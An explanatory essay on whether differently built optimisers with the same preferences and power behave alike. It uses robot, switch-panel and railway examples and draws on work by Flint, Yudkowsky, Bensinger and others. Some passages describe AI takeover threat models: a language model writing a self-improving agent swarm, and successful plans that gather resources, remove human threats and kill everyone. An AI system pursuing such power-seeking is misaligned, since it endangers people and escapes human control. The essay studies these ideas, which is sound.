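# Do differently built optimisers with the same preferences behave alike over long horizons?

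## The claim and the terms it uses

The theory of agents is the part of philosophy, economics and computer science that deals with systems that act to bring about some results rather than others. In this theory, an *optimiser* is a system that reliably moves its surroundings towards states that rank high in some ordering, and still does so after something disturbs it. A person building a house is an optimiser, and so is a chess program, though a much narrower one. Optimisers differ in what they are made of and how they came to exist. One claim in the theory is that, despite these differences, two optimisers with the same preferences and the same power to act on them will behave much alike over long horizons.

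A thought experiment with no known author illustrates the claim with three systems that work towards the same goal. The first is a neural network that learned by trial and error to pursue it. The second is a hand-written planner that searches through possible courses of action and picks the best one for the goal. The third is a heap of matter whose structure, by chance, steers its surroundings towards the goal. If the claim is right, someone who watched the three for long enough would see them do much the same thing.

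The heap is extremely improbable, but it is useful in the example because it has no human engineers. If only the network and the planner behaved alike, their engineers could be the reason. If the heap behaves like them too, the remaining explanation is the preferences, the power and the world that all three share.

### A robot and two taps

This section uses a small example to define its terms. A robot collects water on a floor of square tiles. At each step it moves one tile north, south, east or west, or stays where it is. A slow tap one tile west of its starting tile gives one litre for every step that ends there. A fast tap two tiles east and two tiles north of the starting tile gives three litres.

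- A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment: the robot's tile and the litres in its tank.
- An *outcome* is whatever the preferences rank. Here it is the number of litres in the tank after the last step that counts.
- A *utility function* attaches a number to each outcome, and an optimiser facing a gamble picks the option with the highest average number. If the number is simply the litres, a sure ten litres is exactly as good as an even chance of twenty or nothing. A robot whose utility was the square root of the litres would put all the sure outcomes in the same order and still take the sure ten. *Preferences* therefore means an ordering of gambles as well as of outcomes.
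- A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every history of observations, including histories that never come about. "Walk to the fast tap and stay" is only a fragment of one. A whole policy also covers what to do if somebody carries the robot away.
- The *horizon* is how many future steps count in the preferences.

Changing the horizon, H, can reverse the robot's direction. At the slow tap, the robot collects water from the first step, for a total of H litres. The fast tap is four steps away, so the robot collects nothing in the first three steps and 3(H − 3) litres in total. With a horizon of four steps, the slow tap yields more, by four litres to three. With a horizon of five, the fast tap yields more, by six litres to five, and with a horizon of ten, by 21 to ten. Two robots that value water equally will go in opposite directions if one has a horizon of four steps and the other five.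 The horizon is therefore part of the preferences, and two optimisers with different horizons do not have the same preferences in the sense the claim requires.

Attitudes to risk can also change with the horizon. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025), an agent with a limited budget seeks risk when its horizon is short and becomes neutral or averse to risk as the horizon grows without limit. In the paper, a horizon can be short because somebody programmed it that way or because the agent lacks the computing power for a longer one. A programmed horizon is a difference in preferences, whereas a lack of computing power is a difference in *optimisation power*, which is how small a target an optimiser hits among all possible outcomes (measurable in bits).

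### What counts as an optimiser

If a gust of wind blows a dead robot under the fast tap, the tank fills and the result is as good as any planner could achieve, but nothing involved is an optimiser. A definition of "optimiser" has to exclude this case and still include the heap.

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even when something perturbs it on the way. Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It starts from a guess, works out which direction makes the error smaller, and repeatedly moves the guess a little that way. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 in the middle of the run, the following steps correct it, and with enough time to converge, the final answer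 is the same down to the last bit. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimising system, because moving one changes where they come to rest. Nor is a satellite in orbit, because it stays in the new orbit if something knocks it out of the old one.

This definition applies to a system regardless of where it came from. Flint describes optimising systems as things that people discover rather than design, because the space of possible arrangements of matter already contains countless basins, large and small. The heap and the network qualify on the same terms, and the test for both is whether the robot walks back to the tap after someone puts it down three tiles away.

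An older definition by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, relies on improbability instead. As Flint summarises it, optimisation has taken place when an outcome ranks highly for some agent and was unlikely to come about by itself. This is a natural starting point for measuring optimisation power, but it can't be used to tell luck from planning in a single run, so the recovery test has to come first.

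Flint's definition also fits the claim imperfectly because it applies to a whole closed system, such as the robot, floor and taps together. Flint would rather give up the idea that one part of the system is "the optimiser". A tree grows to full size and sprouts a new trunk if somebody cuts it down, yet it can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. The claim depends on such a division, because it compares different optimisers in the same world. Flint calls the degree to which a system can be divided this way *duality*. A robot with a replaceable controller has a high degree of duality, but the heap may have none, in which case "the same world with a different optimiser in it" has no clear meaning.

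Optimising systems also differ in how well they recover from disturbances. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from any starting point, which makes it a weak optimising system on Flint's account. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers lets the system withstand many more kinds of disturbance. Two optimisers can thus perform equally well when little disturbs them but very differently when something does, so "the same power" has to include how they handle the disturbances they will actually meet. Some trained networks, such as one that only labels faces in pictures, are not optimising systems at all, because they bring nothing back on course. Since every optimising system eventually runs down, Flint suggests that the definition could be stated up to some time T.

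### Two readings of "functionally similar"

In short, the claim is that functionally similar optimisers behave alike. This is either a truism or a substantial thesis, depending on what "functionally similar" means.

"Functionally similar" might mean *having the same policy*, which is to take the same action after every possible history of observations. The claim is then true by definition, because two such systems do the same thing whenever they observe the same things, whatever their preferences or power and however long the horizon. A long list of instructions copied from the planner's behaviour would be functionally similar to the planner in this sense, even though it does no planning.

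Or it might mean *having the same preferences and the same power*. In that case the claim needs an argument, because preferences do not determine a policy. The robot has six shortest routes to the fast tap. If the network goes east first, the planner goes north first, and the heap zigzags, each ends with 21 litres over a horizon of ten, which is the best possible total. They have the same preferences and power but three different policies. Identical behaviour does not imply identical preferences either. A robot with a horizon of five and a robot with a horizon of fifty can take the same steps to the same tap despite having different preferences.

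*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, counts a system as intelligent if it can achieve its goals in varied and general situations, whatever goes on inside it. Neural networks and evolved genetic algorithms qualify, as does tidily written code. This definition is sensible, but it does not imply that two intelligent systems with the same goal will take the same actions. Anyone who infers that from the definition has assumed the claim in dispute.

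There is still a good reason to look at preferences before construction. Flint observes that flipping the sign in a few critical computations of the ball-carrying robot would make it work to put the ball at the highest point of the valley rather than the lowest. The two machines would be physically almost identical but do opposite things, so similar construction does not guarantee similar behaviour.

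### Outcome, strategy, action

The three robots take different routes, but they are alike in how many litres they collect and in their strategy, which is to go straight to the fast tap and stay there. Their single actions differ from the first step. Final outcome, strategy and single action are three *levels of comparison*, and saying that optimisers behave "alike" means little without naming the level.

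Chess has the same structure. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024) discusses Yudkowsky's argument about a beginner playing a grandmaster. The beginner cannot predict the grandmaster's moves in general, since anyone who could would play at least as well. But the beginner can safely predict that the grandmaster will win, will work towards an advantage in pieces or position, and will probably open by advancing a central pawn two squares. Winning is an outcome, working towards an advantage is a strategy, and the pawn move is a single action, which the beginner can guess only because strong players open in so few ways.

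*Instrumental convergence*, a reference entry last edited in 2025, uses the name Vingean uncertainty for the general rule that the stronger a player with a known goal is, the surer an observer can be of the result and the less sure of the exact moves. It also states that two very powerful chess engines are more likely to solve a humanly solvable problem in the same way than two weak ones, whose quirks lead them to odd solutions. These statements are compatible because the first is about how well a weaker observer can predict a strong player, while the second is about how similarly two strong players act. If a position has a single winning line, both engines find it, even though a beginner can't predict their moves. If five moves are equally good, the engines' strength is no reason to expect them to pick the same one. Someone who defends the claim at the level of actions therefore has to show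 that the best action is usually unique, or nearly so.

Two equally powerful optimisers with the same preferences may still reach different outcomes if those preferences rank the outcomes as equal. For example, a tree that loses some branches will still reach its full size, but in a different shape, and Flint counts both shapes as part of the same target set. On the other hand, a description can be so coarse that any two optimisers count as alike, as when "both of them moved about the floor" is used to describe the planner and a robot vacuum cleaner.

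### Functionalism and Swampman

The idea that construction might not matter has a long history in the philosophy of mind. *Functionalism* is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. *Multiple realisability* is the related thesis that very different materials can fill the same role, so that a brain and a circuit might both be in pain. The claim about optimisers is more modest because it concerns only behaviour, not experience. Yet functionalism gives it less support than one might expect. A functionalist who calls two systems equivalent assumes that they share the whole pattern from inputs to outputs, which is close to assuming that they share a policy. The interesting form of the claim about optimisers assumes only that they share preferences and power.

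Philosophers have discussed similar chance arrangements in well-known thought experiments. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning that strikes a dead tree in a swamp, reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his physical replica. This Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to write his articles, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson nevertheless held that the replica means nothing by its words and has no thoughts, because it has never had any dealings with the things it seems to talk about. Ruth Millikan recalls in *On Swampkinds* that she had described a similar accidental double in 1984. She holds that it has no beliefs or intentions because it has no evolutionary history, so nothing in its head has a function.

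If preferences require a history, the heap has no preferences and the three-way comparison cannot be made. That objection is decisive against preferences in the rich sense in which a person hopes for something, but not against preferences as an ordering that fits what a system does and how it recovers. Millikan herself grants that at the moment of its creation Swampman is inwardly exactly like Davidson, and therefore outwardly like him too.

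Swampman is still weak support for the claim. He is a physical copy of Davidson, so he has the same policy, and the likeness in their behaviour is again true by definition. His case shows at most that history makes no difference to behaviour when the structure is the same, but the network, the planner and the heap share neither history nor structure. Even a perfect copy need not do what the original would have done. Read and Allesøe (2019), in *Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson*, object that the thought experiment neglects that Swampman comes into being in a different place from Davidson. This matters for behaviour because someone in a different place sees different things, and the same policy can lead to different actions when the observations differ.

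Millikan also argues that we can learn about humans in general from a few humans because common descent and selection keep them similar, but that no such mechanism connects humans with accidental doubles. If thinking is defined purely by function, in her view, we may be able to deduce much about it by logic or mathematics, but we can learn nothing about it by observation. Likewise, no number of experiments with networks and planners would give us a sample that includes the heap, so we have to deduce any prediction about it from its preferences, its power and its surroundings.

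### Two neighbouring ideas

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that optimisers with different goals will share many subgoals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 statement that some instrumental values raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A machine that makes paperclips and one that makes diamonds have different goals, but both do better if they can move energy and matter efficiently. The claim about the three systems instead keeps the goal the same and varies the construction. The two claims should be kept separate when comparing real systems, because most goals would lead a system to gather resources, and finding that two systems both do so is therefore poor evidence that they share a goal.

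Thorstad also separates the claim that something would help an agent reach a goal from the claim that the agent will pursue it, whereas Bostrom's sentence joins the two. Thorstad writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So in the claim about optimisers, "the same preferences" has to mean the same entire preference ordering, including scruples, and not only the same main goal.

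The other related idea is that sufficiently capable minds come to want the same things, but the claim does not depend on it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which Marks restates for optimisers, conflicts with that idea, since it holds that an optimiser of any possible degree of power can pursue any world state. The reference entry *paperclip maximizer* adds that human values seem unlikely to emerge from a generic optimisation process. The claim is that if a network and a heap have the same preferences, they will act alike over long horizons, which can be true even if no such pair ever exists.

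### The order of the checks

To judge the claim for two given systems, one should start with the argument for it, which explains why the same goal and equal power should lead to the same outcome. The next step is to check the argument's assumptions in order. Preferences come first, because the claim doesn't apply if they differ. The horizon is second, because it determines how many different plans are almost as good as the best one. Beliefs are third. Two robots that both want water will act differently if only one of them expects the fast tap to work, and the question is whether experience removes that difference. The optimiser's own construction is fourth, and it matters once its hardware is a part of the world that can break or that someone can copy. Other agents come last, because they may treat a network and a planner differently, and because the answer then also depends on the rule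 each system uses to turn beliefs and preferences into a choice. After these five checks, one can work out what comparisons of existing systems show.

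## Why the same goal and equal power should give the same outcome

The case for the claim starts from what an observer can predict. Yudkowsky writes in *Optimization* (2008) that the more intelligent he believes a mind to be, the more probability he puts on outcomes that rank high in that mind's preferences. To make the prediction he needs to know what the mind wants and how good it is at getting it. He doesn't need to know how it works inside. The same reasoning about two optimisers at once becomes an argument that their outcomes will be alike:

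1. The two optimisers rank all possible outcomes in the same order.
2. The more power an optimiser has, the fewer outcomes are as good as the one it reaches, or better.
3. Two optimisers with equal and great power therefore both end up in the same small set at the top of the order.
4. The members of that small set are alike.
5. So the two outcomes are alike.

This argument doesn't depend on neurons, code or the history of a heap of matter, so if it works, it works for the network, the planner and the heap. The fourth step is its weak point, because a small set can still have very different members.

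### Measuring the target in bits

Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power makes the second step exact. It starts with the fraction of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the optimiser reached, which is the chance that a random pick would do as well. The optimiser's power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction. An optimiser with 20 bits of power reaches an outcome in about the top millionth of those possible, and each further bit halves that fraction.

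The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of shuffling the letters of a book at random until the result is as good as a Shakespeare play, which would take far more than a trillion attempts.

The target for a more powerful optimiser lies inside the target for a less powerful one with the same preferences, since everything in the top millionth of outcomes is also in the top thousandth. Two optimisers with the same preferences and at least 20 bits of power each are therefore certain to end up in the same top millionth. This part of the argument is sound, and it holds for any two optimisers. They will be alike in how highly each ranks the outcome it achieved.

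But the measure only counts the states in the target, not how far apart they are. Yudkowsky's example of a small target is a Toyota Corolla, since almost no arrangement of its atoms would be a working car. He adds that one could say the same of another car, the Hillman Minx. Both cars belong to a vanishingly small set, yet they are clearly different from each other.

### Twenty switches

A panel of 20 on/off switches has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible settings. Two settings chosen at random differ in ten switches on average.

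Suppose first that the score is the number of switches that are on. One setting scores 20 and twenty settings score 19, so 21 of the 1,048,576 settings score at least 19. An optimiser needs 15.6 bits of power to land reliably in this group. Any two settings in the group differ in at most two switches, because each has at most one switch off. Two optimisers that land in it at random will differ in 1.8 switches on average. The argument holds here, as its defenders say. With more power the outcomes become even more alike, and at 20 bits only one setting is left, so both optimisers must choose it.

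If the score is instead the number of switches on or the number off, whichever is larger, the top group has 42 settings. These are the 21 from before and their mirror images, in which at most one switch is on. This 14.6-bit target is twice as large as the first, a difference of one bit, but two of its members can differ in all 20 switches. Two optimisers that reach it independently have an even chance of being on opposite sides, where they differ in at least 18 switches. On average they differ in ten, the same as two random settings.

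More power does not help in this case. Two settings, all on and all off, tie for the best possible score, so no optimiser can exceed 19 bits, and two perfect optimisers may still disagree about every switch. Similarly, road traffic runs well if everyone drives on the left or if everyone drives on the right, and two equally competent governments can choose differently. Their strategies are alike, since each makes all its drivers keep to one side, but an observer who knows only their preferences and power can't predict which side each will choose.

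The argument therefore needs another premise, that the best outcomes resemble one another in the respect being compared. Many real preferences satisfy it. Suppose two heating controllers each lose points equal to the square of the difference between their room's temperature and 20 degrees. If each ends up within 0.01 points of the best score, each room is within 0.1 degrees of 20, so the two rooms are within 0.2 degrees of each other. In general, the premise holds when the score has a single peak and falls off steeply on every side. It fails when several separate peaks have the same height or when one peak has a wide, flat top. The same condition applies to the moves of two strong chess engines and to whole plans over a long horizon.

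### What a formal definition fixes and leaves open

A recent definition shows the same gap in more general terms. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, define an optimiser purely by what it does to probabilities. It takes three inputs: a number k for its power, a value function that scores every state of the world, and an initial distribution that gives every state some chance. It returns a new distribution over the states, and it has to meet four conditions:

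- With k at zero, the distribution does not change.
- As k rises, the average score never falls.
- As k grows without limit, the chance of a score above any mark short of the maximum approaches 1.
- As k grows without limit, the average score approaches the maximum.

Each of the last two conditions can exclude behaviour that the other allows. If scores have no upper bound, an optimiser could raise the average by putting a tiny chance on ever more valuable states while leaving nearly all the probability on worthless ones. The condition on the chance of a high score excludes this. If scores have no lower bound, an optimiser could put nearly all the probability on good states while an ever smaller chance of ever worse disasters lowered the average. The condition on the average excludes this. Cross and colleagues prove that the two conditions imply each other when scores have both an upper and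 a lower bound, as they do for the switches.

All four conditions concern scores. They guarantee that any two optimisers with the same value function will approach the same value in the limit, but they do not restrict which of several equally good states the optimiser picks. Two of the paper's examples illustrate this. The Boltzmann optimiser multiplies the initial probability of each state by e^(k × score) and rescales the results to add up to one, which shifts probability smoothly towards the better states. The other example puts all the probability on one best state as soon as k is above zero.

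When the score rewards the larger group of switches and all settings are equally likely at the start, the Boltzmann optimiser approaches an even split between all on and all off as its power grows. Of two optimisers that each jump to a single best state, one may always choose all on and the other all off. All three satisfy the definition and get the maximum score. If the initial distribution instead makes all on nine times as likely as all off, the Boltzmann optimiser keeps that ratio however much power it has.

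These differences matter to anyone who cares about something other than the score. Suppose the people who own the panel want as many switches on as possible. The optimiser that chooses all on gives them 20, the one that chooses all off gives them none, and the Boltzmann optimiser gives them ten on average. Cross and colleagues call a value function *catastrophic* if it brings human value down to its minimum whichever optimiser pursues it. In a remark on this definition, they make the general point that some value functions fall outside it because they lower human value with one optimiser and raise it with another.

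Their railway example shows when an optimiser's construction stops affecting the outcome. An agent controls two switches at a junction that two trains are approaching. Humans score the four possible settings 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if one turns, and 0 if both turn, because then they crash. The agent's scores are the same, except that it mistakenly gives the crash a 1. The agent therefore scores the crash highest, so every optimiser that meets the definition will cause it, given enough power.

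But if humans had given the straight setting a perfect 1, the same mistake would produce only a tie, and some optimisers would crash the trains while others would let them through. A crash would be certain with every optimiser only if the agent were wrong about two settings, the crash and the perfect one. The paper's theorem for small worlds like this one follows the same logic. The more states humans regard as perfect, the more errors a value function needs before every optimiser that pursues it ends in disaster.

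### Versions without a mind

Some writers imagine an optimiser without a mind, which would be the most direct way to show that construction is irrelevant. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If the user connects it to a coin and chooses heads, the coin comes up heads, because the machine resets every history in which it doesn't.

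The pump can also make an outcome more or less likely by degrees. With a 99% chance of a reset after heads and a 1% chance after tails, the odds of tails rise from even to 99 to 1. In the story, a man in a wheelchair uses the pump to get his mother out of a burning building. He sets the chance of a reset to fall as she gets farther from the centre of the building. A gas main explodes and throws her body far from the centre, which makes a reset very unlikely.

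Yudkowsky wrote the story to show how much a wish leaves out, and he stresses in a 2024 note that the example is not about artificial intelligence. It still bears on the claim about optimisers, because a mindless device and a ruthless planner with the same scoring rule seem to produce the same explosion. Readers have objected that this depends on how the pump works. The final odds of two outcomes are their ordinary odds multiplied by the ratio of their chances of escaping a reset. Suppose a rescuer would ordinarily reach the mother in one fire in a hundred, and an explosion would throw her clear in one in a million. The rescue starts out 10,000 times as likely, and it remains the more probable outcome unless the settings make the explosion more than 10,000 times as likely as the rescue to escape a reset.

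A planner that picks the highest score would cause the explosion anyway. The pump and the planner can therefore do opposite things with the same scoring rule, because the pump's results partly depend on what was likely to begin with. This objection doesn't defeat the essay's point about wishes, since extreme enough settings would still cause the explosion. But it does show that a method of selection remains when the mind is removed, and that this method can decide the outcome.

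The pump's power is also limited, because Yudkowsky stipulates that the time machine will break down first if the user asks for something too unlikely. A machine that breaks once in a billion runs could not reliably produce an outcome much less likely than one in a billion, which would take about 30 bits of optimisation.

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) tells a story about a language model, a program that predicts text. The model has no wants or memory, and it can't plan for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought. When its user asks for the best way to get many paperclips by tomorrow, it recommends two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts it for a list of ideas and for code to carry out each one, then runs the code. That program is a simple agent with a goal. Veedrac suggests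 that if the user ran it, it might grow into a swarm of programs that improve one another.

The model in the story wrote the program because it had been trained for years to produce good answers, and a program of that kind is a good answer, not because it wanted to become an agent. If this is right, a system without wants and a system that wants paperclips could end up doing the same thing, because both would draw on the same small set of very good answers. But the story is a thought experiment, and its own details weaken this conclusion, since ordering from a shop is also a good answer and is very different from a swarm of programs.

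One critic of this argument accepts that the most agent-like systems would do a task best but doubts that a system has to be agent-like to do it very well. When power is measured in bits, the very top of the ranking may contain only agents, while the set just below it also includes non-agents such as shops. How alike the two systems are then depends on exactly how much power they have.

### Plans at random

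Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, makes the boldest version of the argument. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he locates the danger in plans themselves rather than in whatever makes them. He considers a plan picked at random, with odds that depend on its length, from all written plans that would achieve something extremely difficult, such as a fast computer emulation of a human brain. He expects that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone.

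Bensinger gives several reasons to think that the vast majority of plans that succeed at very difficult tasks, though not all, would endanger people. Such a plan usually brings knowledge and technology that can do many other dangerous things. It is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats. People could get in the way, and their bodies and the resources they live on are made of useful matter. If he is right, very different optimisers that succeed at hard tasks should gather resources and remove threats, because most of the plans available to them involve both.

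Critics reply that "most" means nothing until someone specifies the probabilities. Take the robot from the first section, and let a plan be a list of steps that ends when the robot first arrives at the fast tap, two tiles east and two north. With no walls in the way, there are six such plans with four steps, 24 with five and 156 with six. Only the four-step plans go straight to the tap. If all plans up to a maximum length are equally likely, these make up 20% of the plans when the maximum is five steps, but about 3% when it is six.

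| How the lottery weights plans of up to six steps | Share that go straight to the tap |
|---|---|
| All plans equally likely | 3% |
| Each extra step makes a plan a fifth as likely | 35% |
| Each extra step makes a plan a tenth as likely | 60% |

The floor, the tap and the definition of success are the same in every row. Changing only the lottery can make going straight to the tap normal instead of rare. But under any lottery, all 186 plans include at least two steps east and two steps north, because no plan can reach the tap without them. Every optimiser that succeeds at a difficult task will take the steps the task requires, but how often it takes a step that is merely common among successful plans depends on how it comes up with plans, which is part of its construction.

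Besides the lottery argument, Bensinger makes a separate point on MIRI's page, that current machine learning is on course to produce systems whose plans are more like random ones than like those of a civilisation of brilliant humans. Defenders have restated the argument on that basis. They say that human biology and culture shape the plans humans think of, and that a large artificial network lacks that background, so its plans will differ from ours more than any two people's plans differ from each other. Critics answer that networks trained on human writing pick up human habits of thought, and that the training method has strong biases of its own. Defenders reply that a bias is not reassuring until someone shows that it leads towards safe plans.

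The restated argument may well be a good reason to worry about AI, but it undermines the claim that construction does not matter, because it explains why human and artificial plans differ by pointing to what produces them. Bensinger himself writes that a safe system would need internal machinery that draws on a much narrower range of plans while remaining powerful enough to be useful.

### What "equal power" leaves out

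The small-target argument also assumes that equal power has a clear meaning. An optimiser's power in bits depends on what would have happened without it, which can be described in more than one way. *How to measure optimisation power* raises this problem by asking what exactly "a million random tries" means. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes the choice explicit with a default distribution, which describes what one expects either if nobody acts or after some standard action.

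On the panel, an optimiser that turns all 20 switches on has 20 bits of power if every setting is equally likely by default. If each switch is instead on nine times out of ten by default, all 20 are on by chance 12% of the time, and the same result counts as only about three bits. Two optimisers can therefore be compared only if the same default is used for both.

Even with a shared default, optimisers with similar power can have different strengths. Suppose there are 20 switches, and the score is the number switched on, except that all off scores 21. One optimiser tries each switch in turn and keeps any change that raises the score. The other checks every setting. If at least two switches are on at the start, the first optimiser ends with all of them on, because turning one off never raises the score. The second turns them all off. Their powers are 19 and 20 bits, but they leave every switch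 in opposite positions. If the score were just the number of switches on, both would have exactly 20 bits and reach the same result.

A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* used landscapes to make a similar objection. Climbing the only hill seems to take less power than finding the highest of many peaks, even if the two summits are equally small targets. The reply on the page is that the objection is about effort, whereas the bits measure only how small the target is. This is consistent, but it means we can't predict from equal bits what two optimisers will do on a landscape that is new to them.

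Effort also takes time. In the example above, the first optimiser needs 20 trials and the second needs 1,048,576, which takes twelve days at one trial per second. Two optimisers with equal power in bits can therefore perform very differently on a task with a deadline. A commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that if time and resources don't count, the best method is usually to try everything. Yudkowsky suggests measuring intelligence by dividing optimisation power by the resources used.

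Another problem is that the bits are calculated from a ranking, which doesn't record how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose there are four equally likely outcomes. Optimiser A gets the best or the third-best, with an even chance of each. Optimiser B gets the second-best 99% of the time and the worst 1% of the time. A averages 1.2 bits and B just under one, so A counts as more powerful by this measure, however large or small the gaps between the outcomes are.

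If the outcomes are worth 10, 9, 8 and 0, A also gets slightly more value, at 9 to B's 8.9. But if they are worth 10, 9, 1 and 0, A gets only 5.5 and B still gets 8.9. B now does better, even though the ranking and the bits are the same in both cases. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a reference page, likewise states that an ordering is enough to tell whether a system is moving upwards, but that comparing how strongly two systems do so typically also requires a probability measure or a utility function.

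Yudkowsky anticipated part of this in 2008. For uncertain results, he proposed starting from a utility function and measuring what share of all possible plans have at least as high an expected utility as the chosen plan. This solves the problem with gambles, but it compares plans instead of outcomes. The default is then a distribution over plans, and choosing that distribution raises the same problem as choosing Bensinger's lottery.

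The formal definition by Cross and colleagues does not let us compare the power of different optimisers in practice either, because its number k only orders levels of power within a single optimiser. With the ordinary score and all settings equally likely at the start, a Boltzmann optimiser with k = 1 ends with an average of 14.6 of the 20 switches on, while an optimiser that jumps straight to the best state ends with all 20 on at the same k. The definition makes different optimisers comparable only in the limit of unlimited power, which no real pair of systems reaches.

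### Gradient descent and natural selection

Natural selection and gradient descent are a good test of the claim because they are real optimisers with very different mechanisms. Gradient descent calculates the slope of the function it is minimising and takes a step downhill. Natural selection works without any such calculation, because organisms have offspring with random changes and those that do better leave more descendants. Several researchers have argued that the two become the same in the limit of very small steps. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, proposed one such "limit equivalence" between evolutionary algorithms and *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which estimates the slope from random samples of the data.

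The reasoning is simplest for a single list of numbers, which can represent a genome or the settings of a neural network. Each list has a loss, and lower is better. At every step, a mutation adds a small random amount to each number, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The mutant replaces its parent if the loss falls, and with probability e^(−βd) if the loss rises by d. A larger β makes selection stricter.

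When mutations are tiny, the surface around the parent has an almost constant slope. Mutations across the slope are equally common and equally successful in either direction, so they cancel out. Uphill and downhill mutations are also equally common, but selection rejects a few of the uphill ones. On average, the list therefore moves straight downhill by βσ²/2 times the slope. This is a gradient descent step with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise.

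With β = 2, σ = 0.01 and a constant slope of 1, the average movement per step is 0.0001 and the random movement is about 0.01, a hundred times as much. After 10,000 steps, each adds up to about 1. After a million steps, the list has moved 100 downhill, give or take about 10. On a steady slope, two differently built optimisers therefore look more alike the longer they run, even though almost every step is different.

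Applying the result to biology requires several further assumptions. One version of the proof assumes a fixed measure of fitness, a genome of continuous numbers with a fixed length, mutations that are equally likely in every direction, a population of one or two, and no mixing of genes between individuals. Another version allows a large population whose genes mix completely, which rules out the formation of new species. The author calls all of these approximations and says that none is wholly true of nature. In real populations, for instance, an organism's fitness often depends on what others do.

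The equivalence also fails once the steps have a noticeable size. A gradient step depends only on the slope at the current point, while a mutation tries a different point and succeeds or fails depending on how good that point is. Plain gradient descent therefore stops at the bottom of a shallow valley, where the slope is zero, even if the next valley is deeper. A mutation large enough to cross the ridge can land in the deeper valley, and selection will keep it there. The two processes can therefore end in different places despite having the same preferences and starting point.

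One critic also disputes what such proofs establish, objecting that "mathematically equivalent" ought to mean the same in every detail. In the model of natural selection he was criticising, the noise comes from mutations and has a different distribution from the noise of SGD, which comes from sampling data. The model's step size also depends on the steepness of the slope in a way that varies with the selection rule, whereas plain gradient descent uses a constant learning rate. He adds that some link with the slope was inevitable. If mutations are very small and equally likely in all directions, only the slope distinguishes one direction from another, so almost any method that prefers improvements will follow it.

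The proof's author concedes that he did not show that the noise is the same. But he argues that his models belong to a broad family of stochastic gradient methods, whose members already differ in noise and step size, and that these differences probably don't affect the conclusions people want to draw. The critic answers that engineers care a great deal about such differences, because some members of the family train networks much faster than others and reach solutions with different characteristics.

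The critic is right about the word "equivalent", and the details he lists are the ones that matter for comparing optimisers, because they can determine which valley a process ends up in. Both processes still move in the same direction on average when the steps are very small, but this is partly because they share a method of searching only near their current position. An optimiser that checked every point would have the same preferences and at least as much power, but it would go straight to the deepest valley wherever it started.

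## Checking that two optimisers have the same preferences

The claim about optimisers applies only to a pair that rank all outcomes, and all gambles over outcomes, in the same order. This is hard to establish because two systems with different preferences can behave identically, and a one per cent difference in what they value can lead them to opposite outcomes.

### Equal up to scale and a constant

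Two utility functions express the same preferences if one equals the other times a positive number, plus a constant. Such a change transforms every gamble's average utility in the same way, so it never affects which gamble has the highest average. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that no other change preserves every preference.

One way to compare two functions is to rescale both so that the worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1, then check whether they give the same values to the outcomes in between. Suppose the robot from the first section can end with nothing, 10 litres from the slow tap or 21 litres from the fast one.

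| Utility function | Nothing | 10 litres | 21 litres | 10 litres, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litres | 0 | 10 | 21 | 0.48 |
| Twice the litres, plus 5 | 5 | 25 | 47 | 0.48 |
| Square root of the litres | 0 | 3.16 | 4.58 | 0.69 |

The last column gives the chance of 21 litres at which the robot would find a gamble between 21 litres and nothing as good as a certain ten litres. Robots with either of the first two functions would choose a 60% chance of 21 litres over a certain ten, while the square-root robot would take the ten. On a floor where nothing happens by chance, all three would go to the same tap, so their choices would not reveal the difference between them.

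The two functions must also have the same domain, meaning they rank the same things. One robot may care only about litres of water, while another also cares about scratches on the floor. They agree about any two outcomes that differ only in water, but the second robot will give up some water to avoid scratching the floor. This difference becomes visible when both functions cover litres and scratches, with the first robot's function giving scratches a weight of zero.

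### Paperclips, or paperclips that I make

Two systems can have different preferences even when their goals are worded identically. "Paperclips exist" is an *impersonal* preference, because it doesn't matter who makes them. "I make paperclips" is *self-regarding*, so its meaning depends on which system "I" refers to.

Two hypothetical machines, Left and Right, are in a workshop with 100 metres of wire. Left can make ten paperclips from a metre and Right can make twelve. If both want as many paperclips as possible to exist, both want Right to have all the wire, for a total of 1,200. If each wants to make as many as possible itself, they compete for the wire. They compete because their preferences, written without the word "I", are different functions. One counts Left's paperclips, the other counts Right's, and no rescaling turns one into the other.

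In separate workshops, each machine would use all its wire whether its preferences were impersonal or self-regarding, so a test that runs each system alone can't tell the two kinds of preference apart. Two self-regarding machines may act alike whenever one takes the other's place, but compete when they are put together.

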